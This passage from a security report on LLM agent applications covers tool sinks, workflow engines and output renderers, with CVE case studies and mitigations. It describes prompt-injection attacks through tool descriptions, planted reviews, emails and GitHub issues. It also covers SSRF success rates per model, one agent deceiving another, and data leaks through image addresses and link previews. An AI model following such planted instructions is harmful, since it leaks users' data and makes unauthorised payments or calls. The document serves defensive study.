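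Langroid, another framework, had a similar flaw two years later. Its LanceDocChatAgent answers questions about collections of documents, including questions that need arithmetic, such as the average cost of a repair. The model writes the calculation into a field called `dataframe_calc`, and Langroid passed that field to `pandas.eval()`, a function that evaluates expressions over tables of data. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression there and possibly take over the host machine. Langroid fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-46725, in version 0.53.15 by screening the expression for common attacks. Such screening can miss attacks its developers didn't think of. It would be safer to let the model pick an operation and a column from fixed lists, and have ordinary code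 do the calculation.

Database queries have the same problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount the work of Pedro and colleagues (2025), who studied chatbots built with LangChain. The model wrote a query, and LangChain ran it through a database account that could read and change every table. A visitor with no database access could get the whole table of users by asking for it in plain English. An attacker could also plant a record that made the chatbot tell later visitors there were no job postings. Rules in the prompt against deleting or changing data didn't reliably prevent attacks.

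Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, so the easy versions of this attack may no longer work, but the sink is still there. A parameterised query protects it only when the developer writes the query and the model supplies the values. If the model writes the whole query, the application has to parse it, reject anything that isn't on a list of permitted tables and operations, and run it under a read-only account. That account can still read other people's rows, so it also needs the row-level rules described for the access-control filter.

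In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the sink is a web request. The attacker gets a server to contact an address that only the server can reach, such as an administration page with no password. To test how readily a model would help with such an attack, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, an assistant that answers questions about concerts. Its only tool fetched whatever web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administration service that outsiders couldn't contact directly.

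The experiment consisted of five attacks on seven models, run ten times each. In four, the attacker typed a request into the chat. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review that the assistant read while helping somebody else. The results for the planted review come from a version with a stricter prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

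| Model | Check whether a port is open | Read user records | Delete a record | Make a change that returns no reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
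| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application code was the same for every model, so the company that ran it would have been safe with some models and vulnerable with others. The stricter prompt stopped all four typed attacks. Against the planted review, it reduced GPT-oss's failures from five to none but increased Llama's from six to ten. The review included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and a model may have been more likely to act on that claim when it had just been given such a list.

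The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the ten trials had been independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). But all ten took place in one conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as it went on, so the earlier refusals may have influenced the later ones.

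In TicketOracle, the repair is simple. The model supplies the name of a concert, and ordinary code builds the address. A tool that must fetch arbitrary pages is harder to secure. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown, had an SSRF flaw, CVE-2025-5276. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) describes how a contributor fixed it by accepting only web addresses that didn't point to a private network. A user then pointed out attackers could still bypass the check. A check on the text of an address can miss a public domain name that leads to an internal machine, or a public page that redirects to one. Firewall rules that stop the server from contacting internal addresses would also catch these cases.

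Some tools pass arguments to the operating system's command line, where a semicolon can end one command and begin another. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a command injection flaw in aws-mcp-server, CVE-2025-5277, which Snyk Labs discovered. The server usually ran on a developer's computer, where outsiders couldn't reach it directly, but an attacker could hide an instruction in a code repository that made the developer's assistant add a command to its next call. Developers can avoid the flaw by passing the program's name and its arguments separately, without a command-line interpreter. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that researchers at Tenet Security have since found new ways to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code.

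The parser can itself be a sink, so an attack can succeed before any tool runs. vLLM, widely used software for serving models, has parsers for the tool-call formats of different model families. Its parser for Qwen3 Coder passed arguments of unknown type to Python's `eval()`, which runs text as code, so an attacker who could shape the model's output could run code on the server. A company with no dangerous tools was just as exposed, and a schema check would have come too late. vLLM fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-9141, in version 0.10.1.1. Developers should use a parser that can only produce data and that rejects any value it doesn't recognise.

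### Descriptions and results as untrusted text

Maria's company didn't write the descriptions of the tools it installs. The prompt includes these descriptions whenever the tools are available, even if nobody uses the tools. A malicious tool can therefore affect how the model uses other tools without ever running.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports an example from Microsoft in which a finance agent has tools for vendors, email and adding details to invoices. An outside company runs the invoice tool and changes its description to tell the agent to collect data on unpaid invoices and attach it to the next call. The agent then sends the data out through a tool that the finance department approved. The tool's visible name and summary stay the same, and the task still appears to finish normally.

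MCP allows a server to change its tools at any time, so one review at installation isn't enough. The orchestrator can store a copy of each tool's description when somebody approves it and disable the tool if the text changes. This stops a quiet change like the one in Microsoft's example. It doesn't help if the reviewer missed a malicious instruction in the original, or if the server's code changes while its description stays the same.

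MCP tools can carry annotations, which are labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. In a March article, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that these are only hints, since an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. If the label is missing, the application should assume the tool could be destructive. Shi and colleagues found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, so an application that follows this rule would constantly ask for confirmation. The application can reasonably use labels from the company's own servers, but not from unknown ones, to decide when to ask Maria.

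Tool results are equally untrusted, as the planted review in TicketOracle shows. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its results, and the orchestrator can reject results that don't match it. This works well for a temperature or a ticket number, but a ticket's summary is free text, so an instruction in it would pass the check just as a bad path does.

### More power than the job needs

OWASP uses the term excessive agency for an application that can do more than its job requires. Excessive functionality means it has tools it doesn't need. Excessive permissions means it has unnecessary rights in the systems its tools reach. Excessive autonomy means it can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

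Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and tracking work on it, offers an MCP server for coding agents. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps could manipulate an agent into accessing sensitive data with a developer's permissions. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, says someone could hide such an instruction in a bug report, for example, and warns that the server runs with the user's full permissions.

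This is a confused-deputy attack, so the permission check in Azure DevOps can't stop it. Suppose the developer can open forty code repositories and asks the agent to fix a bug in one. The agent needs access only to that repository, but its tools can reach all forty. If its credential covered only the repository with the bug, the hidden instruction could do much less.

The agent may also have tools that are irrelevant to the bug. In April, Microsoft (2026) added a tool for voting on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. An agent that only summarises bug reports doesn't need this tool, but an attacker could use it to help get a malicious change approved. According to Defra, administrators can limit the server to certain areas, such as work items or wikis. This is useful, but a coding agent can hardly do its job without access to repositories.

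The remaining protection is a person who can refuse a call. The MCP specification recommends this for every application, along with showing the arguments before the call runs, so that the developer might notice an unfamiliar repository. The workflow engine then has to ensure that the approval applies only to the call the developer saw.

Very broad tools are also harder to test. ToFu ran a tool that executes AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac computers, more than 2,000 times without raising an alert. A competing scanner got the same tool to read a system file and reported an exploit. Ananto and colleagues argue that this was a false alarm, because running scripts is the tool's purpose. The tool did work as intended, but an injected instruction could use it to read the same file. Checking arguments cannot make such a tool safe, because it is designed to run any script.

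Even narrow tools can be dangerous in combination. The MCP maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that searches Maria's email and a tool that posts to a website are each fairly safe alone, but an assistant with both can follow a hidden instruction in the supplier's email and post her other messages online. Because users often combine tools from several servers, no single server's developer can judge the risk. The orchestrator can track which tools read outside text and which can send data, and block the sending tools once outside text is in the context window.

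### What each repair leaves open

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | actions unrelated to the task | misuse of the actions it still offers |
| Argument check in code | values outside set limits | harmful values within the limits, and mistakes in the check |
| Sandbox | damage to the rest of the machine | anything the sandbox contains or can contact |
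| Short-lived credential | use after it expires | use before it expires |
| Security-aware description | many unsafe requests | unsafe requests that the model still makes |

If Maria's assistant can create tickets but not delete them, a hidden instruction in the supplier's email can't make it erase the fault's history. The instruction can still make the assistant open hundreds of false tickets, so the server should limit the number of calls. It could also make the assistant copy a rival's price into the summary of a ticket the supplier can read. An argument check wouldn't catch this, because the price is valid text in the right field.

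Argument checks also take a lot of work. Shi and colleagues studied 53 flaws in MCP servers and found that the average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files and took 37.3 days. Of 41 repairs, four left the flaw exploitable. AI doesn't yet make repairs much easier. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agents and models on flaws that attackers exploit through an LLM. On average, 72.3 percent of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, so they either broke the feature or left the flaw in place.

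A sandbox is a closed environment with limited files and network access. If Langroid had evaluated its expressions in one, an attacker could not have reached the rest of the machine, but could still have read any documents inside the sandbox. A sandbox does little to prevent false tickets, because the ticket tool has to contact the ticket system.

What a credential allows matters more than how long it lasts. A short-lived credential limits how long an attacker can use stolen or misused access, but an agent that makes one call a second can make 600 calls before a ten-minute credential expires, and an attacker may need only one. The July 2026 version of MCP also ties a client's credentials to the login server that issued them, so the client can't reuse them with another.

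All these repairs require changes to code or settings. Shi and colleagues tested whether a better tool description could protect a flawed server without changing its code. Their system, SpellSmith, reads a tool's description and schema, predicts which kinds of flaw the tool might have, and adds a warning about which requests the model should refuse. In a separate step, the model reviews each call before it runs.

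Researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in 45 servers and tried them on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61 | 2.19 |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63 | 0.67 |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89 | 0.17 |
| Warning about the predicted flaw | 6.69 | 0.04 |

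With the predicted warning and the review together, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Most of the improvement came from the review, which worked well even with the original descriptions. A warning about the wrong flaw was nearly as effective as one about the right flaw, and much more effective than a general warning, so the predictions may matter less than having any specific warning.

Shi and colleagues consider this approach about as effective as code repairs and much less work. It does save time, since a company can add a warning on the day it learns of a flaw instead of waiting 37 days. The claim about effectiveness is harder to accept. Code repairs failed 9.8 percent of the time and attack prompts succeeded 0.13 percent of the time, but the first figure is a share of repairs and the second a share of attacks, so they can't be compared. The attacks also came from a fixed set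 and arrived in the user's own messages, whereas a real attacker can hide instructions in an email and adapt them until one works. Both measures count only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the model would refuse a legitimate request.

A correct path check works with any model, but a warning in the tool description must be retested whenever the company switches models. The warning is best used as a stopgap until somebody fixes the code. It doesn't protect against a malicious server, because the server's owner writes the description.

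## The workflow engine: carrying out many steps

A single tool call has only a name, arguments and a result, so the workflow engine sets the order of the steps and the branches between them, waits for approvals and determines what to do if no reply comes. It also starts jobs on a schedule, stores the state of unfinished ones, retries failed steps and hands work from one agent to another.

Names for these parts vary. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant with an "orchestrator" that contains a task planner, a task executor and a store of intermediate results. In this report's terms, the executor corresponds to the tool orchestrator, and the planner and store are parts of the workflow engine.

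### A ticket handled overnight

Suppose Maria goes home at 6 p.m. and leaves the assistant a longer job. The assistant should open a ticket for the Leeds fault, watch for the supplier's reply and, if the line is still down at 6 a.m., book a £600 visit from an independent engineer. A developer might write this job as seven states.

| State | What the engine does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | has the orchestrator create the ticket | Waiting if this works, Stuck after three failures |
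| Waiting | sleeps, and checks for new email every hour | Reading if the supplier has written, Asking at 6 a.m. |
| Reading | has the model read the email, and saves a summary | Closed if the fault is fixed, otherwise Waiting |
| Asking | shows Maria the proposed visit | Paying if she approves, Stuck if she refuses or doesn't answer by 9 a.m. |
| Paying | passes the booking to the finance team's agent, which can make payments | Closed if the payment succeeds, another attempt if no reply comes |
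| Closed | ends the job and sends Maria a report | nothing |
| Stuck | stops and asks Maria what to do | whatever she chooses |

The server may restart during the night, so the engine saves a checkpoint after every step. A checkpoint records the current state and everything a later step needs, such as the ticket number and the summary of the supplier's email.

In this design, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills in their content. In many agents, the model instead chooses each next step based on the results so far. Such an agent can handle situations nobody planned for, but a misleading email can then change the order of the steps as well as their content. In the table, no email can move the job from Reading to Paying without Maria's approval.

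### Text that gains trust in storage

At 11 p.m. the supplier writes that the fault persists, and adds in passing that Maria has agreed to use the supplier's own premium call-out service. The model includes both points in its summary, which the engine saves. At 6 a.m. the prompt builder loads the summary under a heading such as "progress so far", and the model proposes the premium service. The claim about Maria first appeared in an email that a role marker labelled as outside text, but in the 6 a.m. prompt it looks like the assistant's own notes.

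Attacks on long-term memory have a similar effect, but the attacker must first get the assistant to remember something, whereas a workflow engine automatically saves the output of every step. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a compromised workflow as a precondition for poisoning shared memory. An attacker does need that to edit the stored record directly, but the supplier only has to email an assistant whose job is to read the supplier's messages.

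The engine can prevent this by storing each value's source and trust level in separate fields, so that the summary still counts as supplier text at 6 a.m. A stricter design saves no free text. The Reading step stores only the email's identifier and one of three values (fixed, not fixed or unknown), so it cannot pass on a claim about premium service. However, later steps lose any detail that has no field, such as the time an engineer will arrive.

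Even the strict design can store a wrong answer as a fact without an attacker. For example, the supplier writes that it expects to restore service by midnight. The model misinterprets this as saying that service is back, and the engine saves "fixed", with no record that the supplier gave only an estimate. Later steps read "fixed" from the company's own database, the job closes, and the Leeds office opens in the morning without a network.

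Long jobs have more chances to go wrong in this way. If each of 50 steps is right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent and no step corrects another, the whole job is right with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this is probably too pessimistic for many jobs. But once "fixed" has been saved, a later step is unlikely to check it again. The engine is safer if it treats the model's reading as unconfirmed and requires other evidence, such as the network team's monitoring data, before it closes the job. If it also records which steps used each value, it can rerun those steps when Maria corrects the value.

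### One approval and two payments

At 6.05 a.m. Maria uses her phone to approve a £600 visit. Suppose the engine records only that she said yes, and has the model write the booking again at 6.40, when the finance agent is free. By then another email has arrived, and the new booking is for a different firm at £900. Maria never approved this payment, even though nobody bypassed the approval step. An approval protects her only if she sees the exact action and it cannot change afterwards.

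Retries can go wrong even when the approved action stays the same. The engine sends the £600 payment and gets no reply for 30 seconds. It cannot determine whether the request never arrived or the payment went through and the reply was lost. Retrying is correct in the first case but pays the engineer twice in the second.

Changing when the engine saves its checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. If it marks the payment as done before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves the engineer unpaid, and if it marks it afterwards, a crash between them makes the restarted engine pay again.

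The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended payment. The engine creates the key once, saves it before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. If the payment service has already processed the key, it returns the earlier result and moves no more money. Ordinary code has to create the key, because a model that rewrites the request might also write a new key. If the payment service doesn't support idempotency keys, the engine can look up whether the payment exists, or move the job to Stuck for a person to check.

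Several layers of an application may also retry independently. If the network library, the engine and the model each make three attempts, a call that keeps failing goes out 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. The Model Context Protocol's advice to return errors to the model is sensible for a mistyped date, but it makes the model one of these layers. Developers should enable retries in only one layer.

### What a loop costs

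An agent that works in a loop usually resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first step reads 2,000, the second 4,000 and the fiftieth 100,000. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × (50 × 51) / 2 = 2,550,000 tokens.

The job produced only 100,000 tokens of text, but the model read 2.55 million. In a 100-step job it would read 10.1 million, about four times as many for twice as many steps. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the 50-step job costs $7.65, which is negligible for a single run. But if any incoming email can start the job, a stranger can run up a bill of $7,650 by sending 1,000 emails. Provider discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps.

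The engine can cut the total for 50 steps to 910,000 tokens by resending only the text of the last ten. But the dropped text may show that a ticket already exists, and without it the agent may open another. Such facts belong in the saved state, from which the engine can add them to every prompt.

OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks includes this problem as unbounded consumption, which Shifat and colleagues define as uncontrolled use of a model that exhausts resources or causes financial loss. The weakness type for allocating resources without limits appears 12 times in the 295 GitHub security advisories they studied. This count is probably a poor measure of how often companies overspend, because a missing limit in a company's own assistant would not normally lead to a public advisory.

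A spending limit works best if the engine checks it before each call, since the company owes the money once the model has run. With a limit of 500,000 tokens, the example job would stop after 21 steps, at 462,000, because the next step would take it to 506,000. The limit has to cover the whole job rather than each agent separately. If every agent can start two more and each gets its own budget, five generations of agents have 31 budgets in total.

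A single limit for the whole company brings a different risk. Someone who floods the assistant with email can use up the day's budget early in the morning, and then nobody can use the assistant. Smaller limits for each user and each outside sender contain the damage. When a job reaches its limit, the engine should finish the current step, save a checkpoint and move the job to Stuck so that Maria can decide whether to continue.

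### One agent obeying another

Maria's assistant cannot make payments, so it sends a request to the finance agent, which can. The model that writes the request has the supplier's emails in its input. If the finance agent carries out every request from the assistant, the supplier could use those emails to trigger payments from the company's bank account, even though both programs work as designed. This is the confused-deputy problem with two deputies, the second of which has more authority than the first.

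A reasonable rule is that a task handed over for Maria can use only the rights that she and the receiving agent both have:

rights(task) = rights(Maria) ∩ rights(finance agent)

If Maria may spend up to £1,000, no message from her assistant can make the finance agent pay £5,000. To apply the rule, the engine has to send her identity and the approved booking as data separate from the model's text, so that the finance agent's code can compare the payment with the booking. The rule doesn't stop a supplier from asking for something within Maria's own rights, so the payment still needs her approval.

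Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»*, reports that one AI bot deceived another and almost compromised a Google code repository, and calls this the first case of an agent recruiting an agent. A stranger can also exploit an agent's greater access without using a second agent. In Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, researchers put instructions in a public issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. An automated job that ran Google's Gemini with an insider's access read the issue. The researchers used a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools to gain Editor rights over a Google Cloud project.

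Agents on different servers also need a network address where they can send each other tasks, and this address can have flaws. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes one in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and workflows. If a company had turned on the agent-to-agent feature and published an agent that required no login, a remote attacker could run code on the server without deceiving any agent. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed the flaw (CVE-2026-19286) on 24 August 2026, and a fixed version is available.

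### Engines that run a stranger's code

Workflow engines often store credentials for every system they connect, and many let developers add their own code to a workflow. An attacker who finds a way to submit code may therefore be able to use those credentials to access the connected systems.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the US government's record of another Langflow flaw, shows how an optional field can have this effect. Langflow lets a company publish a workflow that visitors can run without logging in. The address that starts the workflow also let visitors supply their own workflow definition, which Langflow used instead of the stored one. Definitions can contain Python code, which Langflow ran without a sandbox. Langflow had fixed a similar flaw in 2025 by requiring a login, but that would defeat the purpose of a public workflow, so the engine has to load the definition from its own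 database and accept only input data from the visitor.

SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the security firm Sysdig recorded attacks on its decoy servers on 18 March 2026, less than a day after the flaw was disclosed. On 25 March the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. NVD lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that release to 14 April. Anyone who kept a public server online while waiting for the release was exposed for almost four weeks, so taking the server off the internet was safer.

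CrowdSec reports on a flaw in the code that serves Langflow's profile pictures. Before version 1.7.1, anyone could use it to read other files on the server, including the secret key that signs login tokens. With the key, an attacker can forge an administrator's login. Between 19 and 31 August, CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 internet addresses but could not confirm that any had succeeded. A company that ran an affected version has to update and also replace the key, because a stolen key still works after the update. The first fix compared only the beginning of the file path, the weak check described earlier for the handbook folder. Version 1.9.0 replaced it with a stronger check.

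Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on a later Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which also lets an attacker run Python code without logging in. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws by 30 October, but not the two critical ones that IBM had disclosed two days earlier. One of these bypasses the login, and the other allows code execution. Both affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them.

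Langflow's default settings increased the risk. Up to version 1.12.8, it logged every visitor in as an administrator unless the company turned this off, even though its code included a comment warning that the setting was only for development. Version 1.13.0 turns it off by default. IBM's bulletin also includes a flaw that does involve a model: someone with an ordinary account can get Langflow's built-in assistant to write code that runs operating-system commands. The attacks that need no login are more dangerous because they work whatever model the company uses.

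n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, had a flaw in workflows that begin with a web form. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that if a form accepted files without checking the type of content, an attacker could overwrite an internal object and read any file on the server. In some cases, the attacker could also run code. OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-21858, the maximum severity of 10.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) lists version 1.121.0 as the fix.

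n8n released that version on 18 November 2025, 50 days before it published the advisory. Companies that updated routinely were therefore safe before attackers could read about the flaw. MITRE's record showed no exploitation on 8 January 2026, but that is weak reassurance, since a researcher had published a working exploit only the day before.

### Saved state that runs as code

To save a checkpoint, the engine converts objects in memory into bytes, and to resume a job it rebuilds the objects from those bytes. In some formats, the saved bytes can specify a function for the program to call during rebuilding, so an attacker who can influence the bytes can choose the function.

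LangGraph, a framework for agents that keep state between steps, had this problem. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) describes how an attacker could submit data in one call that ran as code when a later call loaded the checkpoint. The supplier's false claim about premium service also passed through storage, but this attack works on ordinary code and doesn't depend on a model accepting a false claim. The flaw, CVE-2025-64439, was in a fallback format that LangGraph used when its normal one failed. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package fixed it by adding a list of the object types that can be rebuilt when a checkpoint is loaded.

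LangGraph's normal format had a similar weakness. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, found a way to reach it through the function that searches a job's history. LangGraph inserted the names of the search fields directly into a database query, so a crafted name could add a false row to the results. LangGraph then loaded that row as a checkpoint. Because nobody had written the row to the database, restricting write access would not have prevented the attack.

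The attack threatened only companies that ran LangGraph themselves with the SQLite database and let users control the search filter. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, fixed the query on 10 December 2025. It fixed the same flaw for Redis, another database, in February 2026, and repaired the unsafe loading on 5 March. The December fix was enough to stop Porat's attack, and the March fix protects against any other way someone might alter a checkpoint.

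### One edit permission on Google's agent platform

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service agents. Developers can add Python steps, called Code Blocks, to an agent's workflow. Google ran the Code Blocks of all agents in a cloud project in one shared environment, where any Code Block could overwrite the file that ran the others.

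An attacker with permission to edit one agent could therefore add a Code Block that replaced this file. The attacker's version then ran whenever any agent in the project used a Code Block. It could read the whole conversation, send it to an outside server and make the agent ask a customer for a password. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so that the developer saw nothing unusual while the replaced file kept running. The environment also had unrestricted internet access, which bypassed the network controls that customers use to keep data inside Google Cloud.

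Varonis writes that the attacker could take over every agent in the project. The Hacker News (2026) more precisely limits this to agents that use Code Blocks. It adds that the attacker needed the edit permission, and so had to be a malicious insider or someone with a developer's stolen account. The model played no part in the attack.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, but the flaw has no CVE number, so a CVE search would miss it. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google says it knows of no compromised customer, and Varonis found no sign of an attack. This is believable because few people could have carried one out. However, customers' logs did not record the replaced file, so most customers could not have noticed an attack. Customers can check who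 holds the edit permission and search their audit logs for unexpected workflow changes.

Other Dialogflow permissions gave people more power than their names suggested. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) records a missing permission check in workflow import, CVE-2026-4764, which could give a user control of a whole cloud project. Google patched it on 15 March 2026. Tenable found that someone with permission to edit an agent's tools could use the platform's service account to start other Google Cloud programs that they had no permission to run themselves. A company that lets its marketing staff edit a chatbot's wording should therefore check whether the same permission also lets them run code.

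## The renderer: displaying model output

When Maria's overnight job ends, the model writes her a short report. The renderer turns that text into something a browser, chat client or terminal can display. The browser may have to contact other computers to complete the display.

### From text to a network request

Suppose the report includes a picture of the Leeds office. The model writes it in Markdown:

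`The fault is **fixed**. ![Leeds office](https://intranet.example/leeds.png)`

A Markdown library converts this to HTML, the language of web pages:

`<p>The fault is <strong>fixed</strong>. <img src="https://intranet.example/leeds.png" alt="Leeds office"></p>`

The application's code then inserts the HTML into the page. The browser can draw the bold word from the HTML alone, but it has only an address for the picture. So it looks up `intranet.example` in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, then connects to that server and requests the file.

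Anything after a question mark in a web address also goes to the server. Websites use this for details such as a picture's width, but it can be any text, including private data from the conversation. The image leak that Díaz and colleagues describe works this way. The picture doesn't have to exist, because the data leaves with the request.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such a leak from a Bing agent in June 2023. Zenity's *zero click attacks when ttps resurface across platforms* notes that the technique was still relevant more than two years later.

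Model output can also run as a script, mislead a reader or control a terminal. These failures differ in what acts on the output and in whether the user has to click.

| Failure | What acts on the output | Must the user click? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as a script | the browser, inside a page where the user is logged in | usually not, though some previews need one click |
| It triggers a request | the browser loading an image, or a chat service building a link preview | no |
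| It misleads the reader | the reader | usually, because the harm comes from following a link or an instruction |
| It controls a terminal | the terminal program | not to change the screen, but usually to run a command |

### Output that runs as a script

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a page another user trusts. The script can do whatever the page can, such as read the user's login token or send requests in the user's name.

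Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat site. The attacker put an encoded script in the prompt and asked the model to decode it. The site inserted the decoded script into the page as HTML, and the browser ran it. A filter on the prompt would have received only the encoded text, so the check has to run on the model's output. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw.

This was a flaw in the renderer, because the page would have run a script from any other source too. The attack is called reflected XSS if the answer appears immediately in the chat, as it did here. In stored XSS, the application saves the answer and displays it later, possibly to someone else. For example, a hidden instruction in the supplier's email could make Maria's assistant put a script in a ticket summary, and the script would run when an IT administrator opened the ticket. This could happen even if the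 assistant's renderer were perfect, because the ticket system uses its own renderer to display the summary.

Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that display them. The character `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser shows an angle bracket instead of starting a tag. This is a complete fix for plain text, as long as the application escapes the right characters for each place the text appears. Text inside an image's description, for example, also needs its quotation marks escaped. But if the application escapes everything, it can't display bold text or links.

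Sanitising keeps the formatting but removes every HTML element and attribute that isn't on a list of safe ones. It has to happen after the Markdown conversion, because the conversion creates new HTML. For example, a Markdown link contains no HTML tag, but some libraries will convert it into a link that runs a script when the user clicks it.

Some products deliberately run code the model writes. ChatGPT, for example, can display a working preview of a web page inside the chat. The preview runs in a sandboxed frame, a part of the page that can't read the user's login data or contact other websites without consent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes two flaws in this feature.

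The security firm Check Point found that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the frame's permissions still allowed pop-ups that escaped the sandbox. A second frame inside the preview had an unmodified version of the function that opens windows. An attacker could use that function to send chat messages out, and in the desktop application this required no click. The attack worked even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 to limit outgoing requests. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

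Parameter Labs found the other flaw, in which the attacker published a conversation through ChatGPT's normal sharing feature. When the victim opened the link and clicked the preview once, a script ran with access to the victim's logged-in session. If the preview opened automatically, no click was needed. The Hacker News gives no repair date.

### Requests that nobody clicked

Sanitising the output may not prevent data from leaking through an image, because an image with an ordinary web address is valid HTML. The developer also has to limit where the page can send requests.

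A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that the server sends with the page and the browser enforces. A policy for Maria's assistant might allow scripts only from the assistant's own server and images only from the company's intranet. The browser would then refuse to load an image from anywhere else, no matter how the model wrote the address. The policy can also block injected scripts that get past the sanitiser. But it doesn't control where Maria goes when she clicks a link.

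The application can also remove untrusted addresses before they reach the browser. Salesforce does this in Agentforce, its platform for AI agents that work with customer records. PromptArmor's *one key way salesforce mitigates ai risk* explains that the web app replaces any address not on a trusted list with a fixed label, so the browser has nothing to request. Unlike a CSP, this also covers links, but it works only if the filter recognises everything the browser will treat as an address.

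The filter also has to check output before it reaches the browser. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still generating it. If the filter checks only the finished answer, the browser may load an image and leak data through its address before the filter removes it.

Neither protection stops requests from another company's servers. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack fetches the page to show a title and picture. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* points out that Slack does this by default, including for messages posted by apps. If an assistant posts a link to an attacker's server with private data in the address, Slack sends the data there as soon as the message appears. Willison (2024) notes that an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts. This also removes previews of harmless links in those messages, which seems a minor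 drawback for an assistant that can read private data.

### How an approved address can leak data

An allow-list, or list of approved domains, limits which server receives the first request, but that server may pass the data on.

Suppose the company approves `pictures.example`, a service that resizes images from other websites. Its URLs contain the original image's address after a question mark. An attacker can get the model to write a `pictures.example` URL that contains the attacker's own address, with private text attached. The browser sends the request because the domain is approved. The service then tries to fetch the "original" from the attacker's server, and its request delivers the private text. This second request doesn't go through the browser, so the page's policy can't block it. According to Zenity, EchoLeak also got past Copilot's policy through a trusted Microsoft domain.

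With a redirect, the approved server instead directs the browser to another address. The browser checks that address against the policy too and blocks it if its domain isn't on the list. A filter that reads only the model's text checks just the first address and lets it through. This is a good reason to use both protections.

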